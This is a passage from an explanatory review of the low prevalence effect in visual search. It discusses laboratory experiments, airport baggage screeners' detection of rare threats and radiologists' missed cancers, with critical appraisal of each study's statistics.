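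The figure also makes identification errors look less common than they are, because an observer can make one only after looking at the target. Suppose observers miss 60 of 100 targets, about the miss rate of the 141 people in the earlier comparison at 10% prevalence. If 76% of those misses are search errors, the observers never look at about 46 targets. They look at the other 54 and fail to report 14 of them, or roughly one in four. *Fixated but Failed to See*, a conference abstract, reports that the share of targets that people look at without reporting ranges from 2% to 34% across studies. It attributes the variation to prevalence, how much the target stands out and how precisely people know what they are looking for.

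How long people look at each item gives a clue to how identification errors happen. Peltier and Becker found that at low prevalence people looked at non-targets for less time and at targets for longer. They explained this with a drift diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. As evidence about an item builds up, it moves the observer from a starting point towards one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target", and the observer decides on reaching either one. If rarity moves the starting point closer to "not a target", the observer needs less evidence to reject an item and more to accept it. Non-targets then take less time, targets take more, and the observer is more likely to reject an unclear target even when looking straight at it.

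Alternatively, people may give each item a time limit and shorten it when targets are rare, leaving too little time to recognise some targets. This explains the shorter looks at non-targets, but the longer looks at targets fit the shifted starting point better.

Researchers can also study identification errors by taking away the chance to stop early. Hout and colleagues did this in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), which reports four experiments. Alongside ordinary search with eye tracking, they used rapid serial visual presentation, in which items appear one after another at a pace the experimenter sets, so the observer cannot end the series early. Observers still missed rare targets more often, which a lower quitting threshold cannot easily explain. In the ordinary search, people were also slower to respond once their eyes had landed on a rare target, as Peltier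 and Becker also found.

### Guidance towards each target

A missed target does not prove that the searcher stopped too soon, because they may have examined as many items as usual but in an order that left the target until too late.

The order in which a searcher examines objects depends on guidance, the steering of attention towards items that share features with the expected target. Suppose a screener is looking for guns and knives and examines the four objects in each bag that best match them. A partly hidden gun ranks fourth, so the screener looks at it. Later, knives become much more common than guns, and the screener's attention shifts towards thin, blade-like shapes. Two umbrellas and a metal ruler now rank above the gun, which drops to seventh. The screener still examines four objects and spends the same time on the bag, but no longer looks at the gun.

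To separate guidance from stopping, researchers have people search for two targets at once, one rarer than the other. The search for both ends at the same time, so stopping early should affect them equally unless one takes longer to find. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual failures in the selection and identification of low-prevalence targets*, used this kind of task and found that people had trouble both selecting rarer targets for inspection and identifying them once selected. So even when targets as a whole are common, people can miss one kind because it is rare.

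In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used frequent probes to make one target more common in a laboratory experiment. Eye tracking showed that the probes drew attention towards items resembling that target but did not change how many items people examined, which is further evidence for guidance.

Some of the search errors in the 76% figure could have come from weaker guidance towards a rare target instead of an early stop. Peltier and Becker found that observers examined fewer items, which shows that early stopping played a part, but not how large a part.

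### Moving displays

Some searches have no stopping point. A sonar operator or someone watching surveillance video monitors a changing picture and responds only when a target appears. If early stopping causes most of the low prevalence effect, the effect should be much smaller in these searches.

Becker and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024. In their first experiment, 193 online participants each searched for either a T or an L among "offset Ls", shapes halfway between the two letters. For 113 of them, each display of 24 items stood still for six seconds before the next replaced it. The other 80 watched 24 items drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with a new item entering as each old one left. They pressed a key when they saw a target and otherwise did nothing. In both versions, a target appeared in 10% of the six-second periods for some people and in 40% for others. Participants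 were not told whether their answers were right.

In a second experiment, 115 people searched for Ts and Ls at the same time. One letter appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%, so half the periods had a target. The table shows the hit rates, some of them calculated from the reported averages.

| Experiment | Display | Hit rate at 40% | Hit rate at 10% | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
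| One target | Still | 54% | 50% | 4 |
| One target | Moving | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| Two targets | Still | 45% | 41% | 4 |
| Two targets | Moving | 38% | 33% | 5 |

People missed a larger share of the rarer targets in every row, and the drop in detection was about the same size for still and moving displays. Becker and colleagues had expected a smaller effect with moving displays and concluded that quitting thresholds could not account for the results. Earlier research is consistent with this conclusion, including *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, which used a task without separate trials. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley's observers watched for a slightly larger circle in displays that changed at a fixed pace, and they also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

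In still displays, participants found targets across a large part of the screen. In moving displays, the targets they found were concentrated near the top centre, slightly to the left. They seem to have watched one region of the moving displays and waited for items to drift into it. *Sit and wait* had earlier proposed a similar strategy, attending to one or a few places until the target appears there, to explain why people did well in searches where the items kept changing position.

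Becker and colleagues propose that a change in the activation threshold, the level an item must reach before a person examines it closely, explains the misses in both kinds of display. In a moving display, several items are usually inside the watched region at once, and a person can examine only some of them closely. If rarity raises the threshold, fewer items qualify, and more targets drift past unexamined. In a still display, people would stop sooner because the higher threshold leaves them fewer items to examine before answering "no". Becker and colleagues also think that changes in how people judge each item contribute to the misses.

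This departs less from Chun and Wolfe's model than the title of the 2024 paper suggests, because the model already included an activation threshold. It also does not contradict the evidence that people examine fewer items when targets are rare. The disagreement is about whether people raise the threshold for examining an item or decide sooner that they have searched enough.

The experiments are too imprecise to settle this. Based on the reported standard errors, the six-point drop for a single moving target has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the difference between the drops for still and moving displays has a margin of about eight points. If an effect of about five points had disappeared from the moving displays, the first experiment would not have reliably detected the change.

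The prevalence effect was also small in the 2024 experiments. Hit rates at 10% prevalence were only about a tenth lower than at 40%, even in still displays, whereas Peltier and Becker's observers found half as many targets at 10% as at 50%. Observers in the 2024 experiments could not move on by answering early, though the prevalence gap was also narrower and the task differed in other ways. If people miss far fewer rare targets when answering early saves no time, stopping early may still cause much of the effect in work where they set their own pace.

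A higher activation threshold doesn't explain why people missed the rarer letter more often in the two-target experiment. Targets appeared in half the periods for everyone, and each person applied the same threshold to both letters, so raising it would have made people miss more of both. Either the rarer letter must have received a lower activation score, which is a change in guidance, or people must have demanded more evidence before reporting it.

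Becker and colleagues also did not track eye movements in this study, and they acknowledge that participants may have "quit" the moving displays by looking away or no longer searching. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue that such lapses are the main cause of missed rare targets even in ordinary search. Eye tracking would show whether participants kept watching the moving displays and whether their eyes ever landed on the targets they missed.

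## Hasty key presses and wandering attention

A searcher can look at a target, recognise it and still answer "no". In most laboratory searches people answer by pressing one of two keys, and when targets are rare they press the "no" key almost every time. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that pressing "no" becomes a habit, so people do it before they can stop themselves. If so, in many of the extra misses at low prevalence, the searcher found the target but pressed the wrong key.

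### Taking back an answer

Fleck and Mitroff tested this with the ten observers who could take back an answer. Each display contained 3, 6, 12 or 18 objects and disappeared as soon as the observer answered. The next display appeared half a second later, and while it was on the screen the observer could press the escape key to reverse the previous answer. Everyone did 200 searches at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The table shows the miss rates, including the correction group's rates before and after corrections.

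| Prevalence | No correction possible | Correction group, first answers | Correction group, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so having the key did not make people search more carefully. Observers were not just changing answers at random, since about 94% of the corrections undid misses. After the corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically reliable effect, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that it does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves.

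The figures support the weaker conclusion that corrections reduced the rise in the miss rate between 50% and 2% prevalence, from 19 percentage points to six. The ten observers in the correction group searched for 200 rare targets in total, missed about 54 at first and corrected about 34 of those misses. With so few observers, a real rise of six points could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

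Habit also cannot explain all the corrections. At 50% prevalence, observers had no reason to form a habit of pressing "no", yet they corrected about half of their misses there too. Some of these errors probably came from answering in a hurry.

Response times also suggest haste. At 2% prevalence, observers who could not correct their answers searched on average 231 milliseconds faster in the trials leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a hit. After a miss, observers were 161 milliseconds slower than just before the target appeared, although nobody had told them about the error. Fleck and Mitroff took this slowing as a sign that observers had noticed their mistake. Part of it may be a return to their usual pace after an unusually fast spell, but the corrections show directly that people notice many of their own misses. Chun and Wolfe's rule, under which a miss lengthens the next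 search, could therefore work to some extent without feedback.

We cannot tell from a correction when the observer recognised the tool. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, distinguish between pressing the wrong key and noticing the target too late. Fleck and Mitroff allowed for both, since an image of the display may linger in the mind after the display disappears. Someone who recognises the hammer only after pressing "no" has stopped searching too soon, as we would expect if their quitting threshold had dropped. Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people give up in less time than they need, on average, to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people give up in less time than they need to respond to one. The correction key helps in either case, so we cannot use it to tell which description is right.

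### When the target is hard to recognise

The tools in Fleck and Mitroff's search task were easy to recognise and never overlapped with other objects. A screener looking at an X-ray image of a packed bag may never recognise the gun, in which case the miss is not a hasty key press that the screener could correct.

In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe replied to Fleck and Mitroff with three experiments that used realistic X-ray images of luggage. Observers still missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare, even if they could take back their previous answer or had to confirm each one. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) also notes that being able to correct answers had only a marginal effect in difficult searches. Rich and colleagues similarly write that corrections and slower answers helped in easier tasks but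 not in harder baggage searches.

Wolfe's laboratory had also tried to slow people down with "speeding tickets", penalties for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that observers then had to judge time as well as search, and that they might simply wait before starting to look. They also thought the delay might be too short to overcome the habit of answering "no". These objections are reasonable, but they do not apply to the 2009 experiments, in which observers could correct a slip without keeping track of time.

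Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment at 98% prevalence also counts against the idea that habit makes people answer hastily. "Yes" was the habitual answer there, but observers did not give it any faster.

Fleck and Mitroff did not expect hasty answers to explain errors in radiology. Their observers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 images a day. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, but Fleck and Mitroff warned that the images and the screeners' motivation also differ from those in the laboratory. Hasty answers probably cause many misses in fast searches for obvious targets and far fewer when the target is hard to recognise.

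### Asking people what they were thinking about

People can also miss a target because they are thinking about something else. Dewis and colleagues call this mind wandering and expected it to be more common when targets are rare, because long runs of target-free displays are boring. They recruited 71 people online and analysed results from 60, excluding seven who spent over a minute on a single search and four who repeatedly answered in under a quarter of a second.

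Participants looked for a T of a particular colour among Ls of various colours, with 16 letters in each display. Everyone did 1,420 searches. Targets appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, participants answered a thought question about whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were told that mind wandering was normal and asked to answer honestly. They received no feedback, so that they would not report a wandering mind just because they had learned of an error.

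Asking thought questions on a quarter of trials is unusually frequent, but the high rate was necessary because people in the low-prevalence group saw only 142 targets each. Even at that rate, the study could link a hit or a miss to a thought question only about 36 times per person.

The usual low prevalence effect appeared. When targets were rare, people missed a larger share of them and answered "no" faster on trials without a target. They also missed more targets when they said their minds had been wandering.

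Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models that included or left out prevalence and mind wandering. They judged the models by Bayes factors, which express how much better one model accounts for the data than another, and by a measure of how well each model should predict new searches. For displays with a target, models without mind wandering did far worse on both measures. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence, and Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explained most of the low prevalence effect.

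### How much mind wandering explains

The best model includes no effect of prevalence on accuracy or on how often people's minds wander. But if prevalence did not affect accuracy, there would be no low prevalence effect, and the same participants had just shown one. Dewis and colleagues call the absence of both effects an extreme position and do not adopt it. They think the most likely explanation is that rare targets make people's minds wander more, which causes misses, and that prevalence also affects performance directly.

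The comparison gives only limited support for leaving prevalence out. The Bayes factors favoured the best model over those that kept some role for prevalence by a factor of about eight to ten. The differences on the predictive measure were too small to be reliable by the study's own standard. The first step of the analysis, which estimated the effects of both factors together, also showed a clear direct effect of prevalence on hits.

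The models were also better suited to detecting an effect of mind wandering than one of prevalence. Each model gave every participant a personal baseline for accuracy. Suppose everyone in the low-prevalence group finds 60% of targets and everyone in the other group finds 80%. A model with personal baselines can match both figures without using prevalence, because each person searched at only one prevalence. Mind wandering varied within each person's searches, so a fixed baseline could not account for its effect. Leaving out prevalence therefore worsens a model's fit much less than leaving out mind wandering, even if both cause misses.

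Mind wandering would also have to increase a great deal to produce a large low prevalence effect. If people missed 20% of targets when focused and 40% when their minds wandered, raising the share of searches with a wandering mind from 30% to 50% would raise the overall miss rate from 26% to 30%. Even going from no mind wandering to constant mind wandering would add only 20 points, slightly less than the 21-point rise among Fleck and Mitroff's observers who could not correct their answers. Dewis and colleagues found that mind wandering did more harm when targets were rare, which would make its contribution larger. In that case, though, the number of lapses is only part of the explanation, because rarity also changes what happens during a lapse.

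False alarms also suggest that low prevalence doesn't cause misses mainly by making people's minds wander. When people's minds were wandering, they missed more targets and also made more false alarms in target-free displays. But Dewis and colleagues found fewer false alarms at 10% prevalence than at 50%. A stricter criterion for reporting a target more easily explains why low prevalence increases misses and reduces false alarms.

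There is a similar conflict in search times, because mind wandering made target-free searches slightly longer while low prevalence made them shorter. More mind wandering therefore cannot be the reason people stop early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of eye-tracking research, reports that people also look at fewer objects as prevalence falls. A distracted searcher might do that too, but would then have to spend longer on each object for the whole search to take longer. Peltier and Becker, however, found that people looked at each non-target for less time when targets were rare.

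Mind wandering fits identification errors better. Dewis and colleagues suggest that it takes mental resources away from the search, which could explain why people are slower to recognise a rare target once they look at it and sometimes fail to recognise it. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not check whether participants had looked at the targets they missed.

### Can we trust the reports?

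In answering the thought questions, participants reported clearly more mind wandering at low prevalence only when the display had contained a target. They could not know in advance whether a display contained one, so at the start of a search their minds should have been wandering equally often in both kinds of display. The difference must therefore come from something that happened after the search began, or from how participants answered the questions afterwards.

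People may be judging their attention partly by what they have just found. Finding a T after a long run of target-free displays may make someone realise that their mind had wandered. When half the displays contain a T, people have less reason to notice a lapse and may take each find as proof that they were paying attention. The difference was about as large when the analysis included only searches where people found the target, so the low-prevalence group's extra misses are not enough to explain it.

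Target-free displays are a better guide to how often people's minds wander, because no target can affect what they report. These displays also made up 90% of the searches at low prevalence, including the long, boring runs that were supposed to cause mind wandering. Here too, people reported slightly more mind wandering at low prevalence, but the difference was not reliable. The estimates don't rule out a modest real increase.

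Dewis and colleagues think they may have underestimated the role of mind wandering, because asking people a question about every four searches may have kept bringing their attention back to the task. They propose repeating the experiment with and without the questions. They also expect the effects to differ in harder searches, since people can often spot a T while distracted but may need their full attention to find a hidden weapon.

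*Errors in visual search* (2024) offers some indirect evidence that attention matters. It concludes that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random and may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. Brief lapses of attention would produce random misses, but so would stopping early, if chance decides whether the searcher reaches the target before giving up.

The absence of feedback may also have made the role of mind wandering look larger. In Cox's search for a T among Ls, prevalence reliably affected misses and search times only when participants received feedback. Dewis and colleagues found a prevalence effect without feedback, but feedback would probably have made the criterion shift larger, as it did across the studies Caruso and colleagues combined. Mind wandering would then account for a smaller share of the misses.

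The study measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it, so tiredness or low motivation could have caused both mind wandering and misses at particular points in the session. The results are good evidence that people miss more targets during lapses of attention, but weak evidence that lapses cause most of the low prevalence effect.

### Rare targets and time on task

Attention can also fade over a long session. People watching for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is easy to confuse with the low prevalence effect, because jobs that involve watching for rare events are often long and monotonous. In a plot of miss rate against time, with one line for each prevalence, the vigilance decrement is the upward slope of each line and the low prevalence effect is the gap between the lines.

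The effects of rare targets and fatigue can be hard to separate in experiments, because researchers need many more searches to collect enough misses when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff's observers did five times as many searches at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Half did the 2% block first and half last, and the order made no systematic difference. If the extra misses had come mainly from fatigue over the 80-minute session, they should have been concentrated in whichever block came last.

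The 2% block was longer whichever order the blocks came in, so fatigue within it could still have caused some of the misses, despite a break after every 200 searches. But the 50% and 10% blocks had 200 searches each, and in the group that could not correct answers, the miss rate still rose from 10% at 50% prevalence to 19% at 10% prevalence. Both groups in the study by Dewis and colleagues also did the same number of searches, so a longer session cannot explain why one group missed more.

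In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment with rising and falling prevalence, observers again became more willing to report a target and searched for longer when targets became more common, even though they had been working longer by then. Fatigue alone would not produce that recovery. Breaks and shorter shifts may therefore limit screeners' decline over time without removing the effect of rarity.

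## Airport baggage screening

Each cabin bag at a checkpoint passes through an X-ray machine, and a screener studies the image. Objects in the image overlap, and their colours depend on their material and thickness. Metal appears blue and improvised bombs typically appear orange. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, the screener decides whether the bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item. Suspicious bags go to a second search, usually by hand and with a test for traces of explosives. A false alarm therefore takes a few minutes to resolve, but a missed bomb could bring down an aircraft.

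### How rare real threats are

The list of prohibited items is long and changes as new threats emerge. Some of these items, such as bottles of liquid and forgotten razor blades, are common in bags, but weapons are rare. According to RTI International's *Basic and applied science improve airport security screening*, American officers screened 1.6 billion carry-on bags in 2015 and found 2,600 guns, or about one in 615,000 bags. At five bags a minute, an officer would look at X-ray images for about 2,000 hours to find one gun.

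The true number of guns is unknown, but even if officers had missed 95% of them, there would have been only 52,000, or about one for every 31,000 bags. Even then, guns would be hundreds of times rarer than the 1% or 2% that laboratory researchers call low prevalence.

Real threats also occur too rarely to give screeners feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds artificial threats to about 1% to 4% of bag images and tells screeners whether they caught them. Screeners at those airports see a threat every few dozen bags, though almost all are fake.

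### Officers and screeners under test

Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US officers to see whether people with professional training also miss rare threats. According to GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, new officers spend 40 hours in the classroom and another 60 learning on the job, and they have to pass certification tests before they may screen.

The officers took part in two experiments, each with five sets of bags. In the first three sets, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and officers received no feedback. In the fourth set, half the bags contained a threat, and officers received full feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers were better at finding threats when there were more of them, and that the improvement carried over to the last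 set.

Trained officers therefore do worse when threats are rare, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from prevalence, because feedback began when threats became common and the officers had already practised on three sets by then. The carry-over to the fifth set does not isolate the effect of prevalence either, since practice and feedback could both have lasting benefits. If half the officers had started with the high-prevalence set, practice would have affected both conditions equally.

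Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), describes an experiment that Buser and two colleagues published in 2020. In it, 71 working screeners took an hour-long test twice, three to five weeks apart. Threats appeared in 12.5% of the images in one session and 50% in the other, and some screeners started with the low prevalence and others with the high. Guns, knives and bombs were equally common. A new block of 72 images began every five minutes, and only the first 24 in each block counted, so the results compare fast and slow screeners on the same bags.

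When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image. Volunteers show the same pattern, but these participants had worked as screeners for about two years on average. However, a prevalence of 12.5% is far higher than any screener encounters at work.

Sensitivity was harder to interpret. Calculated in the usual way, d′ was higher when threats were rare, as though screeners had become better at recognising threats while looking at each image for less time. Buser and her colleagues find this implausible. They blame the assumption behind d′ that the bell curves for targets and non-targets have the same width. A gun lying flat is easy to recognise in an X-ray image, while one seen end-on may look like almost nothing, so the evidence from threats could well vary more than the evidence from harmless bags. A related measure,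 d_a, allows for curves of different widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the non-target curve divided by the width of the target curve. If the widths are equal, s is 1 and d_a equals d′. The estimated value of s was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89, so the target curve was about one and a half times as wide as the non-target curve.

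Suppose a screener's hit rate falls from 85% to 69% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 3%. Then d′ rises from 2.07 to 2.38, while d_a with s at 0.65 stays at about 2.0. The rise in d′ suggests that the screener improved, but the nearly constant d_a suggests that only the criterion changed. A steady d′ in a baggage search may therefore hide a small loss of sensitivity at low prevalence.

The researchers estimated s from how hit rates and false alarm rates differed between the two prevalences. This method assumes that prevalence changed only the criterion, so the same data cannot show that sensitivity stayed constant. Earlier studies of X-ray searches found values of s close to 0.6, which makes the estimate more credible, but the fall in hits and false alarms is better supported.

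### Common threats and rare ones

Guns, knives and bombs were equally frequent in that experiment, but at a checkpoint a screener may see many bottles of liquid and never a bomb. The evidence on the effect of one kind of threat being much rarer than another comes from volunteers. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, had 18 students look for metal weapons and bombs in displays of 12 X-rayed objects. The students had no experience with such images, and a tone sounded after each error.

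When the students searched for metal weapons and bombs at once, half the displays contained a threat. For six students, metal weapons appeared in 45% of the displays and bombs in 5%. Another six had the reverse, and for the remaining six, each kind appeared in 25%. All the students also searched for each kind alone, again with a threat in half the displays.

Students missed more metal weapons, and took longer to find the ones they found, when the weapons appeared in 5% of displays rather than 45%. A habit of pressing "no" cannot explain this, because everyone had equal reason to press "yes" and "no". Students with one rare threat also did not answer "no" any faster overall than students with two equally common threats. Godwin and colleagues conclude that people set a separate criterion for each kind of target and demand more evidence for the rare kind. Weaker guidance towards the rare kind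 could also explain these results, and the researchers recommended eye tracking to test this.

The result for bombs is weaker, because neither misses nor response times changed reliably with how often bombs appeared. An effect appeared only when the researchers divided each person's response time by their accuracy. That score gets worse even if people only become slower, so the effect does not show that they missed a larger share of bombs when bombs were rare. Six students who each saw 24 rare threats over three sessions also provide little data, and the comparison was between different students, who may have differed in ability.

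Students were also worse at detecting threats when they had to look for two kinds at once. Average d′ was 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone, but 1.8 for both together. Students took longer to clear a harmless display when looking for both, even if one kind was rare, so they were still looking for the rare kind.

A threat that appears in one bag in 1,000 turns up only about once in a typical laboratory session. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this limitation by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-ray images of luggage. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the game provided data from about 200 million trials.

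The game had 78 illegal items, including scissors, water bottles, guns and dynamite. Thirty of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Across the items, the hit rate followed the logarithm of frequency:

hit rate = a + b × log(frequency)

On such a curve, every halving of an item's frequency lowers the hit rate by the same number of percentage points. As a rough reading of the group averages, players find 92% of items that appear in 1% of bags and 27% of those that appear in 0.1%. Each halving then lowers the hit rate by about 20 points, to about 72% at a frequency of 0.5% and 53% at 0.25%. The hit rate would reach zero at a frequency of about 0.04%. Real guns are far rarer still, so the curve cannot be extended to them. It has to flatten somewhere, because a hit rate cannot go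 below zero.

Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in hit rate between items (adjusted R² = 0.92). This does not prove that rarity caused the misses, because the researchers analysed data from an existing game and did not randomly assign which items would be rare. If the rare items were also smaller or harder to recognise, players would have missed them more often at any frequency. Difficulty is unlikely to have followed frequency so closely by chance, but the game's designers could have deliberately made the hardest items rare.

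Players may also not have known what the rarest items looked like, because they had hardly ever seen them, whereas screeners learn to recognise bombs in training even if they never see one at work. The players were anonymous people passing the time on their phones, and they faced no consequences for missing a target. The 27% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many bombs a screener would miss.

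Mitroff suspects that people focus on what they see often and look less carefully for the rest. In Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), he says it makes sense not to waste energy looking for something that hardly ever appears. His explanation fits the students' results with metal weapons. If it holds for screeners, often finding water bottles does little to keep them alert to bombs and may even distract them.

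### Long sessions at the screen

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, then require at least ten minutes away from the images. Buser, citing an airport security expert, traces the limit to laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, which often sets in after 15 to 20 minutes. Airports would like longer sessions because some now have screeners work in a separate room, and walking between it and the checkpoint takes time.

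The 2020 experiment tested the limit as well as prevalence. One group of screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked for an hour without a break. *Science & Security* (2018) describes the set-up. It is the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich organisation that conducted the research with Oslo Airport and sells training software for screeners. Screeners had up to 12 seconds to mark each bag "OK" or "NOT OK", and they had to point to any threat and say what kind it was.

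Hit rates did not fall over the hour in either group, and breaks made no difference to performance. Sensitivity improved slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because screeners were getting used to the test. Those who worked without breaks reported more stress, but the averages were low in both groups (1.7 without breaks and 1.4 with them, on a scale from 1 to 5). CASRA warns that screeners may have tried harder because they knew it was a test, and that managing one such hour does not mean they could manage several a day for months.

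The screeners' criterion did change with time. Between the first 20 minutes and the second, it became stricter at 12.5% prevalence and more lenient at 50%, then stayed steady. The researchers had told the screeners the prevalence beforehand, but the screeners seem to have needed to experience it before adjusting fully.

Field data are slightly less reassuring about long sessions. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed responses to artificial threats at an international airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. According to Buser's summary, the hit rate fell by two percentage points over a session, but only when screeners had to examine more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds. The system did not record false alarms, so the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become worse at recognising threats or less willing to report them.

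Buser and her colleagues followed up with a four-month study at a European airport, published in 2023. One group of screeners could work for up to an hour at a time and stop whenever they felt tired, while a control group kept to 20 minutes. The analysis of long sessions covered 22 screeners, 1,170 sessions and about 250,000 images, of which over 6,000 contained an artificial threat.

The hit rate did not fall reliably with time overall. The researchers report that it fell when the workload was high, in line with Meuter and Lacherez, and stayed stable at low and average workloads. However, the thesis prints a positive coefficient for the combined effect of time and workload on hits, which would mean that hit rates held up better under a high workload. The sign is probably a misprint, since the written results and the abstract agree with each other.

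As a session went on, screeners also worked faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search, whereas in a classic vigilance decrement people become slower and raise more false alarms. The researchers favour Rubinstein's theory that screeners save effort by reporting fewer threats as the work becomes more demanding. However, the number of bags sent for a search only roughly measures false alarms, because some of those bags did contain prohibited items.

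Screeners in the long-session group chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average, and most survey respondents said continuing became hard after 30 to 40 minutes. The results for later minutes therefore come from screeners who still felt able to continue, and could make long sessions look safer than a compulsory hour would be. Differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in hits, compared with under 2% for time spent screening, workload, time of day and date combined.

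Both field studies measured how working screeners perform over a session in which threats are always rare. Because neither study varied prevalence, they do not show how many more threats the same screeners would catch if threats were common.

### Covert tests

Government agencies test checkpoints by sending undercover staff through with fake weapons, and failure rates are often high. Police Magazine (2007) reports that screeners failed to stop fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites a source who put the failure rate in a later, classified series at around 80%. IFSEC Global's *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%* describes tests with mock knives, guns and explosives.

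Researchers sometimes compare miss rates from covert tests with laboratory results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that the high miss rate for rare targets in the laboratory mirrors the difficulties of baggage screeners, who have miss rates as high as 95%. But the low prevalence effect is the difference between the miss rates for rare and common targets, and a covert test measures only the rate for rare ones. If screeners missed 75% of the fake bombs in a covert test but would still miss 70% if half of all passengers carried one, rarity would explain only five percentage points of the failure rate.

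Many of the failures may not involve searching an X-ray image. Undercover staff can carry items on their bodies past metal detectors and body scanners, and the classified tests found weaknesses in equipment and procedures as well as in screeners' performance. Testers also choose what to hide and how well to hide it, and a dismantled bomb spread through a suitcase is much harder to recognise than a handgun lying flat, whatever the prevalence.

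Results from a European airport show how much these other factors can matter. Buser reports that in 1,194 covert tests, screeners there caught 79.5% of the knives, guns and bombs that testers tried to smuggle through in their bags. They missed about 20%, compared with 60% to 80% in the American tests. Real threats are very rare in both places, so rarity is unlikely to explain most of the gap, unless the airports differed greatly in how many artificial threats they showed their screeners. To measure the effect of prevalence, testers would have to hide the same items in the same way during periods when screeners saw many threats and periods when they saw few.

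## Reading medical images

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, had radiologists at a Boston hospital read the same mammograms in two settings, one where cancers were rare and one where they were common.

### Known cancers in routine screening

The researchers chose 100 cases, 50 with a cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at screening, and biopsies had confirmed them. The others came from mammograms taken one or two years before a cancer was found. The original reader had passed these images as normal, but Birdwell, a radiologist, could see the lesion in hindsight. The 50 normal cases had at least two years of follow-up without any sign of cancer.

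Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to the hospital's routine screening work under invented names. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part. Each case appeared only once, so only one radiologist read it. The researchers added the cases slowly, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none said they had recognised a test case as out of place.

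Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases contained a cancer. Evans and colleagues excluded a radiologist's laboratory reading of any case that radiologist had already read in the clinic, so that memory could not help. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the miss and false alarm rates.

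| Setting | Prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically reliable, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the clinic, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the lesions were visible. Most of the seven had high difficulty ratings, so they were not especially easy cases.

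The clinical miss rate is based on only 15 misses, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true gap between the two settings could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 31 points.

### What else differed between clinic and laboratory

The two phases differed in readers as well as prevalence. Fourteen radiologists read the cases in the clinic and only six in the laboratory, so the six might have been better readers. However, the same six had done 41% of the clinical readings. Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only those readings, though the smaller sample made the result less certain.

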